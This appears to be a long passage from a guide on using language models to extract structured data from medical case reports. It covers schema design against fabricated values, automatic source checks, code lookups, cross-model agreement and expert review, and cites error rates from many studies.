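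Retrying after a validation error, as many software libraries do automatically, made the problem worse. Barali and Paudel took replies that fell short of an unenforced minimum and sent them back once with the error message. The share of these lists with too many entries rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3. Across all five runs, the final shares ranged from 44% to 82%. The retry turned some complete, correct replies into padded lists.

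Turning on reasoning does not reliably prevent padding either. Under an unenforced minimum, Qwen3.5-9B returned too many entries in 81% to 83% of its lists with reasoning on, compared with 43% to 47% with it off. The other two models tested showed smaller increases. A phrase search found mentions of the shortage in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning for almost 90% of its padded outputs.

Removing the minimum list length is safer. If a researcher wants to catch suspiciously short drug lists, software can flag those rows for review without sending them back to the model.

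### When the prompt and the schema conflict

A minimum count conflicts with an instruction to list only what the text contains. Usman tested a similar conflict by telling six models not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no reaction data. This instruction had lowered fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier, free-text version of the task. With the schema that had no escape values, it made no difference for four of the six models. One of these, GPT-5.5, fabricated in every trial with and without the instruction. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, although the schema did not permit null. Opus seldom fabricated in either condition.

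Each model had only ten trials with the instruction. Ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true fabrication rate as low as about 70%, so the trials could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the instruction clearly did not make the schema safe for those four models.

Field names can also act as instructions, because the model generates each name before the value that follows it. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed the name of a reasoning field from "steps" to a full instruction to solve the problem step by step, and kept everything else the same, including the prompt. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 61% to 48%. When the prompt also included the instruction, Llama's accuracy rose to 68%. The effects of the two instructions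 were not additive, and they varied by model.

Le did not test extraction, but the mechanism is relevant to it. A field called "drug_that_caused_parkinsonism" presupposes that the report identifies a cause, while "drugs_taken" does not. Similarly, the field description "the type of tremor" is better written as "the type of tremor, if the report states it". A researcher who adds a schema to a working prompt should therefore test for fabricated values again, using the prompt and schema together.

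### Escape values in clinical text

Open-weight models used escape values much more readily in a study of emergency notes than in PhantomFill. *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 290 Italian notes, using a form with 134 items. (A case report form is a questionnaire for collecting patients' data in a study, not a published case report.) Every item accepted "unknown", which was the correct answer for 96.4% of them. The model entered a value for only 6.2% of those items. In PhantomFill, the same model fabricated a value in every trial, even though escape values were available.

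The difference may come from the questions. Kaczmarek and colleagues asked about one item at a time, and most notes had nothing to do with most items. Usman's posts included figures that a model could use to guess the public's mood. A model that invented a tremor type would also be working from a clue, so that case may be closer to PhantomFill than the average item on the emergency form is.

Even at a rate of 6.2%, fabrications made up between 62% and 79% of all the values Llama entered, because so many items had no answer in the notes and Llama gave the right value for only 43% of the items that did have one. The exact share depends on how many of Llama's other errors were wrong values and how many were omissions.

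A model can still fill in wrong values when the prompt lets it answer "not available". *Converting Annotated Clinical Cases into Structured Case Report Forms* (Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini, 2025) tested models on published clinical cases, which are closer to case reports. The prompts offered "not available" for missing information, and about 9% of the test items on examinations and laboratory results had a value. For those items in English, GPT-4o had a recall of 84% and a precision of 42%, or about 70 correct values and 96 wrong ones. Some of the wrong values may be correct findings in different words, because the scoring required nearly exact matches.

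### Separating the status from the value

A status field records whether an item is present, absent or not reported, separately from its value. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, used one to calculate risk scores from 1,200 synthetic emergency notes. For each input, such as a symptom or a blood pressure, the model returned a status, a value, a unit and an exact quotation. Software then identified any missing inputs that could change the patient's risk category and requested them from a simulated clinician.

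When the software treated missing inputs as normal, it put 8.5% of patients in a risk category that was too low, compared with 0.1% when it kept missing inputs as unknown. The study also included 584 published case reports. Only 52% of them contained enough facts to determine the risk category, and treating missing inputs as normal gave the correct category in 69%.

Models are not always consistent in separating "absent" from "not reported". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, ran three differently worded prompts on hospital discharge summaries. All three used the same 17 fields and allowed the answers "yes", "no" and "not documented". Of the disagreements between prompts, 69% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". Murin had no reference answers, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy. Written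 definitions, such as the one for falls, can remove some of the ambiguity.

### Five design rules

These experiments support the following rules to different degrees.

| Rule | Evidence for it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Put an escape value in every closed list | GPT-5.5 fabricated in 100% of Usman's trials without escape values and in none with them | Many open-weight models ignored the escape values |
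| Allow null in other fields that may lack an answer | The same trials, in which text fields and lists accepted null | The trials did not test null separately |
| Set no minimum length for a list | Barali and Paudel found padding in all nine sets, including medication lists | They tested no proprietary models |
| Record the status separately from the value | Treating missing inputs as normal misclassified patients in Vera Zúñiga's study | The accuracy figures come mostly from synthetic notes |
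| Put a supporting quotation beside each value | A reader or a program can compare it with the report | None of these studies isolated its effect on fabrication |

The last rule has the weakest evidence. A quotation makes a fabricated value easier to find but may not prevent it. GPT-5.5 invented the mood of all 20 customers even though the schema also had a field for a representative quotation, which the model left without content. In the study by Wiest and colleagues, a small Llama 2 model invented both the finding and the excerpt.

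The quotation field also needs an escape value. If the schema requires at least one character of quoted text, the model has to supply text even when the report has none to quote. Allowing an empty string avoids this.

### A corrected schema

The schema below applies the five rules to three fields of the invented report. Its outcome field uses the same values as the prompt for that field, and each quotation comes before the answer it supports.

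```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "tremor": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "quote": {
          "type": "string",
          "description": "Exact words about this patient's tremor, or empty"
        },
        "status": {
          "type": "string",
          "enum": ["present", "absent", "not reported"]
        },
        "kind": {
          "type": "string",
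          "enum": ["rest", "postural", "kinetic", "more than one", "not reported"]
        }
      },
      "required": ["quote", "status", "kind"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    "drugs": {
      "type": "array",
      "description": "Every drug this patient took, or an empty list",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "quote": {"type": "string"},
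          "name": {"type": "string"},
          "dose": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
        },
        "required": ["quote", "name", "dose"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "outcome": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "quote": {
          "type": "string",
          "description": "Exact words about this patient's outcome, or empty"
        },
        "value": {
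          "type": "string",
          "enum": ["resolved", "improved", "unchanged", "worse", "not reported"]
        }
      },
      "required": ["quote", "value"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  },
  "required": ["tremor", "drugs", "outcome"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An accurate output is now valid:

```json
{
  "tremor": {
    "quote": "developed rigidity and tremor",
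    "status": "present",
    "kind": "not reported"
  },
  "drugs": [
    {"quote": "taking haloperidol and lisinopril", "name": "haloperidol", "dose": null},
    {"quote": "taking haloperidol and lisinopril", "name": "lisinopril", "dose": null}
  ],
  "outcome": {"quote": "", "value": "not reported"}
}
```

The separate status and kind fields let the model record the tremor without guessing its type.

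The schema still allows some contradictions, such as a tremor marked absent but given the kind "rest". Software can flag these afterwards. An empty drug list could mean that the patient took no drugs or that the report doesn't mention any. A project that needs to tell these apart should add a status field for the whole list.

### When the escape is too easy

A model can also use an escape value such as "unknown" when the report does contain the answer. In Vera Zúñiga's study, Qwen3.5-9B gave the label "unknown" to 17% of the findings that the notes explicitly ruled out. This did little harm there, because the software could ask the simulated clinician about any finding that mattered. A researcher working from published case reports usually has nobody to ask, so the extracted data would list falls as "not reported" even when the report says the patient denied them.

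*sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (Sommer, Till and Matthes, 2026) measured the tradeoff on English translations of Italian emergency notes. The model, MedGemma 27B, could always answer "unknown". In some versions, it first decided whether the note contained any information about an item and extracted a value only if the answer was yes. Some versions also included ten worked examples per item.

The published error rates add up to 100% for each version, so they appear to cover every answer except correct uses of "unknown". If so, they convert to the following counts per 100 values stated in the notes.

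| Version | Correct values | Unsupported values | Values missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 96 | 1,207 | 4 |
| Presence check | 77 | 194 | 23 |
| Worked examples | 81 | 102 | 19 |
| Both | 73 | 81 | 27 |

The presence check removed more than four-fifths of the unsupported values, but the share of stated values that the model missed rose from 4% to 23%. Worked examples alone removed more unsupported values than the check did, and the model missed fewer stated ones. Adding the check to the examples removed another 21 unsupported values and lost about seven correct ones. These figures are rough because Sommer and colleagues drew their development data from the official training set, which had only ten notes.

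Few researchers would accept 1,207 unsupported values to save 19 correct ones, but the choice between the last two rows is less obvious. As with a cautious prompt, it depends on how much worse a fabricated value is than a missing one for the field being extracted.

Removing the escape value from a field such as age, which nearly every case report gives, would prevent needless blanks but force the model to fabricate an age for the few reports that omit it. Clearer definitions and worked examples are a better remedy for needless blanks, because the model can still answer correctly when a report gives no value.

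## Checking extracted values against the report automatically

Once a model has returned its values and quotations, software can compare them with the case report before anyone reads them. The simplest method is a source check, which tests whether a value or quotation occurs in the original text. Software can also apply rules, look up medical codes or use a second model. The following entries for the invented report are all wrong, and each needs a different check.

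| Wrong entry | Quotation returned with it | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose: 5 mg | "haloperidol 5 mg daily" | search for the quotation in the report |
| Tremor type: rest | "rigidity and tremor" | search for the value in the quotation |
| Outcome: resolved | "Published cases usually resolve" | rule that flags outcomes quoted from the discussion |
| Falls: yes | "denied falls" | second model that compares the value with the quotation |
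| Drugs: haloperidol only | "haloperidol" | second model that extracts the drugs again |

### Exact matches

An exact source check searches the report for the quotation as an unbroken string of characters. Both texts first need the same capitalisation, spacing and style of quotation marks. Converting a PDF to text can change all of these, and can leave a hyphen where a word was split across two lines.

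A genuine quotation can fail the check. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes an exact check on 5,427,588 quotations about plants and animals, of which 90.12% occurred word for word in the stored descriptions. Some of the remaining half a million were genuine. The database put a backslash before every quotation mark, so any quotation that contained a quotation mark failed. Other genuine quotations failed because they came from summary cards that the search did not cover.

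*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which measures how well models support clinical claims with quotations, also accepts quotations that match after normalisation or that leave words out. Leaving words out is risky in case reports because it can reverse the meaning. For example, "The patient … falls" is a shortened quotation from the invented report, and the missing word is "denied". Software that accepts shortened quotations should at least flag them.

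A second search can test whether a number or drug name appears in the quotation given for it. Searching the whole report for a short value is much less informative, because a "5" could come from a laboratory result or a reference number. Values from a closed list need a different approach, because a report may say that a rash "cleared" where the schema uses "resolved".

### Real quotations that support the wrong value

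*Mitigating Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Information Extraction* (2024) counts three kinds of error separately: an item that does not exist in the text, an item that exists but is the wrong one, and the right item with the wrong classification. A source check can catch only the first kind. In Barali and Paudel's padding experiment, about half of the surplus entries would have passed a source check.

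A search finds words without interpreting them, so it would accept "denied falls" as evidence of a fall. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), which ran an exact check on aviation reports, therefore treats a match as evidence that a reader can trace the quotation. It separately scores whether the extracted concept is correct.

*Verifiable by Construction* combines the two questions in a stricter measure. A claim counts as certified only if at least one of its quotations passes the source check and the quotations that pass fully support it. The denominator includes claims with no quotation, so a model cannot improve its score by quoting only when the evidence is easy to find. The measure would also work for the filled fields of a table.

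If software records where each quotation occurs in the report, it can catch some that come from the wrong place. For example, it can flag an outcome quoted from the discussion, or a value for patient 2 quoted from the paragraph about patient 1. Someone still has to read the flagged entries, since some will be correct.

### Approximate matches and the token set ratio

An approximate match tolerates differences in wording. One common measure is the token set ratio, which runs from 0 to 100. "Token" here means a whole word. The software reduces the source and the extraction to sets of distinct words, ignoring order and repetition, and then builds three strings:

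1. the words that both texts share
2. the shared words, followed by the words found only in the source
3. the shared words, followed by the words found only in the extraction

The check compares the strings in pairs and keeps the highest similarity. The similarity of two strings is roughly twice the number of matching characters, divided by the total number of characters in both.

If every word of the extraction occurs somewhere in the source, the third string is the same as the first, so the score is 100. For example, "severe fever" scores 100 against "The patient had no fever but reported a severe headache," even though the patient had no fever and "severe" describes the headache.

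Words missing from the source lower the score only in proportion to their length. For "haloperidol 5 mg", the software compares the 11 characters of "haloperidol" with the 16 characters of the full entry. The score is 2 × 11 / 27, or about 81 out of 100. The table shows this and other extractions from the invented report.

| Extraction | Correct? | Exact match | Token set ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
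| "haloperidol and lisinopril" | yes | yes | 100 |
| "denied tremor" | no | no | 100 |
| "haloperidol 5 mg" | no | no | 81 |
| "61-year-old woman" | yes, if the researcher accepts the inference from "nulliparous" | no | 79 |
| "rest tremor" | no | no | 71 |

No threshold separates the correct entries from the wrong ones, because the fabricated dose scores higher than the correct description of the patient. The problem is worse in a full-length report, whose many different words can easily form a false combination. Comparing each entry with one sentence at a time would help, though "severe fever" would still score 100 against the sentence about the headache.

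### CaseReportCollective

Zhang, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of matching in *CaseReportCollective*, where they used Llama 3 8B to extract findings in 14 clinical categories from 85,961 open-access case reports published between 1986 and early 2024. Using prompts from CaseReportBench, they instructed the model to copy wording from the report. The mean exact match score was 0.59 and the mean token set ratio was 87%.

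To turn nested output into simple lists, the software joined each field name to its value, giving entries such as "blood_pressure: 125/70 mmHg". A report is unlikely to contain that exact string even when the value is right, so the first figure, 41%, is not the share of findings that the model invented. The second figure, 87%, may include incorrect findings, since the token set ratio can give a false statement a perfect score.

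The model also extracted a disease label from the title of each report, and a student under medical oversight compared 400 of these labels with the titles. The student judged 19 of them (4.75%, 95% confidence interval about 3% to 7%) to be hallucinations, including labels that were too general and labels that named a procedure instead of a disease. A title is one line long and usually names the disease, so this rate does not apply to the clinical fields, which the model had to find in reports averaging 3,462 words.

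### Range and consistency rules

Software can detect some errors without the report. A range rule can reject an age of 610, and a consistency rule can flag fields that contradict each other, such as an absent tremor with the type "rest". Software should also flag any value other than "not reported" that has an empty quotation. Specialist fields allow more specific rules. According to Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, a score below 2.0 on the disability scale for multiple sclerosis rules out any restriction on walking distance. Software could therefore flag a record that combines a score of 1.5 with a walking limit of 200 metres.

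Range rules catch copying mistakes better than fabricated values, because models fill gaps with typical values, such as 5 mg of haloperidol, that are well within any sensible range. Clinicians often publish a case because something about it was extreme, so an out-of-range value may be genuine and the most important fact in the report. Software should therefore flag such values rather than delete them.

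Counting how often each field is filled can reveal problems that checking individual values would miss. In CaseReportCollective, the digestive system category contains only 71 entries from 85,961 reports, while the medical history category contains more than half a million. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reports may say little about digestion or that the model had trouble recognising it. The second explanation is much more likely, given how many diseases affect digestion.

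Fewer missing values than expected can indicate fabrication. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B, assigned a sex to all but 0.2% of the patients in CaseReportCollective, whereas the hand-compiled records by Danis and colleagues leave it out for about 24%. The two collections cover different kinds of report, so the gap alone is not proof of fabrication, but it is a good reason to read some of the reports that do not mention the patient's sex.

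### Looking up medical codes

Researchers often want a standard code for each finding, so that "tremor" and "shaking" count as the same thing. SNOMED CT, an international medical vocabulary, gives each concept a numeric code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to supply these codes for terms in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of their codes did not exist in the current US edition. Counting each distinct code once raised the range to 19% to 55%, because most invented codes appeared only a few times.

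Telling the models exactly which terms to code did not help. They invented the most codes for common blood test abbreviations, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests.

Software can reject most of the invented codes with a short calculation, because the last digit of every SNOMED CT code is a check digit that depends on the digits before it. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. A random last digit would be right one time in ten, so software should also look up each code in the edition the project uses. The lookup can also identify withdrawn codes, which made up about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes the models produced from memory, and codes that belong to another organisation's edition, such as that of the UK's National Health Service.

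Looking up a code can confirm that it exists, but not that it is correct. When the models were given the terms to code, only 35% of the real codes GPT-5.2 returned matched the reference, compared with 48% for Sonnet and 52% for Opus. These figures may understate the models' accuracy, because Born and colleagues built the reference partly with their own company's software and acknowledge that this favours the software's choices. Even so, a lookup would have passed many wrong codes.

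In another test, software searched SNOMED CT for the five concepts closest to each term, and the model had to choose one. This almost eliminated nonexistent codes, but precision was only 16% to 20%. The remaining errors were harder to detect because nearly every code now passed the lookup. Printing each code's official name beside the words from the report helps. A reader could then see that a model had chosen the code for rest tremor when the clinicians wrote only "tremor".

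### A second model as auditor

A second model can judge whether a report supports a value, which no search for matching words can do. Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English Benchmarks*, published a prompt for such an audit. Their benchmark, ClinicalBr, consists of structured records from 2,892 Brazilian case reports, in Portuguese and English. The auditor receives the full report and the extracted JSON, and its instructions cover three checks:

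1. Every clinical claim in the record must have support in the report. The auditor flags any date, laboratory value, drug, finding or diagnosis that does not appear there.
2. The record must include the important details, such as key examination findings and the outcome.
3. The diagnosis must match the one that the report states or clearly implies.

The auditor should accept minor rewording, summaries and translation, and should not check ICD-10 codes, which are standard codes for diagnoses. A record passes only if its accuracy score is at least 0.85 and the auditor has found no hallucinations. A single fabricated value therefore fails the record, even if everything else is correct.

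Souza and colleagues do not report how many records failed or how often a clinician would have agreed with the auditor, so the prompt's accuracy is unknown. The prompt also does not explicitly check that a fact belongs to the right patient. For a table of case reports, a narrower question would probably work better, such as "Does this quotation state the outcome of this patient's parkinsonism?" A separate verdict for each field also shows which value to correct.

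Automatic auditing has performed only moderately well on medical summaries. *CARE* (2026) compares automatic labels with those of two clinicians on three sets of summaries. In the largest set, with 465 sentences, the clinicians marked 32 and 28 sentences as hallucinations and agreed on 24 of them. The automatic labeller marked 22, including 16 of the first clinician's and 13 of the second's, so it missed about half of what each clinician found. F1 scores for the automatic labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.56 across the three sets, compared with 0.44 to 0.80 between the clinicians. An auditor may do better at checking a single field against a quotation, which is a simpler task.

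The choice of auditor also affects the result. In the news summaries that Atasoy and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged substantially more hallucinations than GPT-5 Mini. A project that reports an audited error rate should name the auditing model and test it on values that people have already checked. The auditor should also be a different model from the extractor. Oami and colleagues note that several extraction studies let a model assess its own output, which raises concerns about bias.

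### Agreement between two models

A second model can extract the same fields without seeing the first model's answers. Software then accepts the answers that match and flags the rest. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, credit this method with cutting hallucination from about 2.5% to 0.25%. The figures come from a study by Khan and colleagues, *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted 23 fields from 17 publications about prostate cancer trials.

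GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated 2.3% of the 391 answers in the test, and Claude 3 Opus hallucinated 2.8%. The two models agreed on 342 answers, of which 0.25%, or about one, were hallucinated. On the 49 where they disagreed, the hallucination rate was 27% for GPT-4 Turbo and 41% for Claude. The fabricated values were therefore concentrated in the 13% of fields that still needed a decision, though comparing answers did not stop either model from fabricating.

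About 6% of the matching answers were still wrong. Their precision was 1.00 and their recall 0.92, so most of the errors were values stated in the report that both models had missed. Agreement on "not reported" is therefore less reliable than agreement on a value.

Khan and colleagues then showed each model the other's answer for the 49 disagreements and asked it to reconsider. The models came to agree on 25, but only 76% of these answers were correct and about 8% were hallucinations. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when one model has seen the other's answer. Software should record whether two answers matched from the start or only after the models reconsidered.

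A third model allows a majority vote. Poser and colleagues extracted 18 fields from each of 30 German outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis and accepted any answer that at least two of three models gave. The vote produced 36 errors in 540 values, compared with 52 for the best single model. The researchers considered only eight of the 36 to be real errors of content. However, they had refined the prompt on the same 30 reports, so the error rate might be higher on new reports. Only three values had no majority, so reviewing only those would have caught none of the 36 errors.

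Requiring more models to agree makes the test stricter, but wrong values can still pass. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 22 fields from 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer in 46% of the cases analysed. Of these unanimous answers, 14.2% did not match the experts' reference exactly, and 4.7% were still wrong after reviewers allowed for differences in wording.

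Unanimous answers matched the reference exactly in 97% of cases for simple fields, 73% for moderately difficult ones and 38% for the most difficult, though only 21 answers to the most difficult fields were unanimous. The study provides little evidence about fabrication in empty fields, because all four models answered "not reported" for only eight of 2,002 items.

Differences in wording can create false disagreements. In 345 cases, all four answers differed, but in 96% of these cases at least one answer had the same meaning as the reference. Closed lists and standard units reduce the number of correct values that software flags.

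### Why models make the same mistakes

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields from eight studies of knee surgery. GPT-5.2 was wrong in 25 fields and Gemini in 21, not counting partly correct answers. Both models were wrong in 15 of the same fields. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about one (25 × 21 / 384). Both were only partly correct in another 28 fields.

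The study reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but its detailed counts add up to 339 of 384, or 88%. In the other 12%, a reviewer who only chose between the two models' answers could not have picked a fully correct one.

Some fields are harder than others, and this alone makes different models' errors coincide. Models are also trained on overlapping text, so they may treat the same value as typical. Suppose two models independently guess the invented patient's tremor type, each answering "rest" 80% of the time and each of the other two types 10% of the time. They will give the same unsupported answer in 66% of attempts (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

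The shared prompt and schema can also cause errors. A second model cannot make up for a vague question or a missing escape value, because it receives the same instructions as the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both were wrong, two related Llama models chose the same option 97% of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size, and also between more accurate models. Choosing models from different developers should therefore make their errors more independent, but choosing the two most accurate models may not.

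Running one model several times is an even weaker test. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), repeating an assessment with the same model barely changed its agreement with human reviewers, which peaked at 89.2% with five runs. Gong and colleagues cite an investigation in which reproducibility fell from 94.1% to 77.2% when a paper did not report the information. An answer that changes between runs is therefore a useful sign that the information may be missing from the paper, but many answers stay the same even when it is missing.

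## Review by a medical expert and what it catches

Automatic checks leave some questions unanswered, such as whether "resolved" describes this patient or patients in general, so most projects have a person compare the extracted values with the report. But "reviewed by an expert" can mean that one person skimmed a tenth of the rows, or that two people filled in the whole table again without seeing the model's answers.

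### Who can check which field

The fields of the invented report call for different kinds of knowledge.

| Field | Suitable reviewer | What the reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Age, dose | anyone trained on the field definitions | which patient a number belongs to |
| Sex, falls | someone used to reading clinical notes | what "nulliparous" and "denied falls" mean |
| Tremor type | a neurologist or a trained rater | that "pill-rolling" describes a rest tremor and "coarse" does not |
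| Outcome | a clinician who treats the condition | whether "back to baseline" amounts to "resolved" |

Clinical knowledge does not guarantee accurate data entry. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compares a clinical research assistant with three models that ran on a local computer. Each had to fill 185 fields for 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The research assistant was right in 98.4% of fields and rarely misread a finding. A typical mistake was to read the three dimensions of a nodule correctly but not split them across the three fields provided.

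The best of the models, gpt-oss-20b, was right in 86.0% of fields. It was more accurate on dates (97%) and numbers (93%) than on free text (80%) and closed lists (77%), where it had trouble with negation and terminology. The breakdown by field type must leave out some answers, because 157 of the fields were closed lists and the overall figure could not otherwise exceed 81%. The pattern still suggests having software check formats while a clinician concentrates on the fields that need interpretation.

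Checking some extracted fields doesn't require a clinician. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*, used the model Qwen3 to extract descriptions of four anatomical features from the records of children having urological surgery. A senior medical informatics engineer compared the output with the original text for 500 randomly chosen cases. The average scores for the four features were 99.6%, 99.2%, 98.9% and 93.4%. An engineer can judge whether an extracted description matches the original, which was most of the task, but deciding whether a patient had recovered would require a clinician.

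The scoring makes these results hard to use as fabrication rates. An entry with any fabricated content scored zero, while an incomplete entry lost points in proportion to what was missing. An average of 93.4% could therefore mean 32 fabricated entries among the 500, or no fabricated entries and many omissions. Only one person checked the entries, so it is also unknown how a second person would have scored them.

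### One reviewer or two

*Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores* (Zhang, Jethani and colleagues, 2024) shows how often a second reviewer disagrees with the first. GPT-4 extracted the scores and dates of two dementia tests from hospital notes, and 22 medically trained reviewers checked the results. Two reviewers independently read each of 309 notes and disagreed about something in 69 of them (22%). Of the 88 separate disagreements, 62 were about whether the model had missed a result and 26 were about whether the results it gave were correct. Another 413 notes had one reviewer each. At the same rate, a second reviewer would have disagreed with the first on about 92 of them.

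The reviewers also answered yes-or-no questions about each note, and these answers indicated far fewer model errors than their own corrections did. They judged the model's answer on the Clinical Dementia Rating, the rarer of the two tests, correct in 98% of 722 notes, leaving about 14 with an error. Yet the model had listed a rating in 76 notes for which the corrected data contained none. The study does not explain the gap, though some of it may come from the way software read the corrected lists. Whatever the cause, a project that reports the result of its review should count corrections to individual values, since an overall verdict can hide them.

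When two reviewers disagreed in the dementia study, a third read the note and the majority decided. Voting is quick, but two people who overlooked the same sentence can outvote the one who found it. It is better to ask each reviewer to point to the passage that supports their answer. If only one can, that reviewer's answer is accepted. If both can, the definition of the field probably allows two readings, which may also be why CaseReportBench's specialists so often disagreed.

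### Correcting a draft or extracting blind

Reviewers usually see the model's draft and correct it. This is quick, but it means their answers are not independent of the model's. Zhang and colleagues built their reference answers this way and acknowledge that it may have favoured GPT-4. Their agreement figures are consistent with that. For scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, the more common test, agreement between two reviewers was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.94 when GPT-4 was counted as a third rater, so the reviewers agreed more with the draft than with each other. This could be because they deferred to the draft, or because GPT-4 was usually right when one of them made a mistake. Agreement on the dates, however, fell from 0.93 to 0.87 when GPT-4 was included.

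In blind extraction, a reviewer fills in the fields before seeing the model's answers. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a systematic review, two people independently extracted all the data and only then compared their table with the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The authors chose this order to reduce the risk from hallucinations. The model can't influence the human answers this way, but the method saves no time because people still do all the extraction themselves.

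A cheaper design replaces one of the two people with an AI tool. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* set out to test whether ChatGPT or Elicit, a commercial research tool, could fill that role. The remaining person still works without seeing the tool's answers, and someone checks the source wherever the two sets of answers differ. This check misses mistakes that the person and the model share, just as comparing two models does. Shared mistakes are probably rarer between a person and a model, though, since the research assistant in the endometriosis study tended to fail on different fields from the model.

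One table can also combine the designs. For the invented report, a reviewer could extract the outcome without seeing the model's draft, because a fabricated outcome would do the most damage. For age and drugs, the reviewer could correct the model's draft.

### Empty fields and links to the source

Many reviews cover only the values that the model filled in. In the small test described earlier, the model filled 62 of 100 fields, seven of them wrongly, and left out two values that were stated in the report. A perfect reviewer of the filled fields would find all seven wrong values but neither omission. To find the omissions, the reviewer has to search the report for values for the 38 empty fields. Each empty field also takes longer to check than a filled one, because the reviewer has to read the whole report to confirm that a value is missing, while a single passage can be enough to confirm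 one that is there.

People also leave out stated values, which can make a model appear to fabricate. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on German notes about men receiving radiotherapy for prostate cancer and compared its output with a research database that hospital staff had filled in. One field was the date of the first ECOG score, which grades how well a patient copes with daily activities. For 24 patients, the model supplied a date where the database had none, and scoring against the database would count all 24 dates as fabricated.

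When the researchers went back to the 24 notes, they found that 23 contained a date that staff had not entered and one had no date. The model had given the right date for 14 of the 23 patients, and reviewers who treated the existing database as the truth would have deleted those correct values. For the other nine, the model gave eight wrong dates and one placeholder for a missing value.

Reviewers can check filled fields much faster when each value links to its source passage. Li and colleagues recommend such links so that reviewers can judge a value without rereading the report, and Elicit advertises that users can reach the quotation, table or figure behind every extracted value in one click. For a case report, the link should open the passage in place, with its heading visible. A reviewer might accept "Published cases usually resolve" as evidence for the outcome field if it appeared alone,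 but would find it much less convincing under the heading "Discussion".

Links don't help a reviewer check empty fields, because those fields have no source passage to open. They may also make omissions harder to find, since a reviewer who moves from link to link reads only the sentences that the model selected. If the model leaves lisinopril out of the drug list, for example, no link leads to the sentence that mentions it. A reviewer can look for omissions by checking the empty fields in a separate pass, and software can help by highlighting words that often accompany the missing item, such as "mg" for a dose or "follow-up" for an outcome.

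### How often people make mistakes

Reviewers are sometimes less accurate than the models they check. Two larger studies compared people with models on published research. Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, reproduced the data table of an earlier review of AI in medical education. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested extraction within six ongoing systematic reviews. The table also includes the two studies of clinical text.

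| Study | What people extracted | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports | 1.6% of fields |
| Long and colleagues | 17 answers from each of 187 publications | 4.4% of answers inaccurate |
| Nachbar and colleagues | routine data on ten radiotherapy patients | about 7.5% of values needed correction |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 9,341 items from 63 studies | 11.0% of items |

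The rates are not comparable. In the ultrasound study, a field counted as correct if both the assistant and the reference left it empty, and with 185 fields per report this may have happened often. The radiotherapy figure comes from staff entering data during ordinary hospital work, and it includes values they had left out. Most of the corrections were to dates, which the notes sometimes gave more than once or only in part.

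Long and colleagues found inaccuracies in 1.5% of GPT-4o's answers, about a third of the human rate. Another 18.3% differed from the human answers only in interpretation or level of detail. The design favoured the model in two ways. The researchers had refined each prompt on the same publications used in the comparison, until GPT-4o's answers matched the human ones as closely as possible. They also used GPT-5 mini, from the same developer, to check both sets of answers against the publications before classifying the errors themselves. They examined only answers that differed, so they did not count mistakes that the people and GPT-4o shared.

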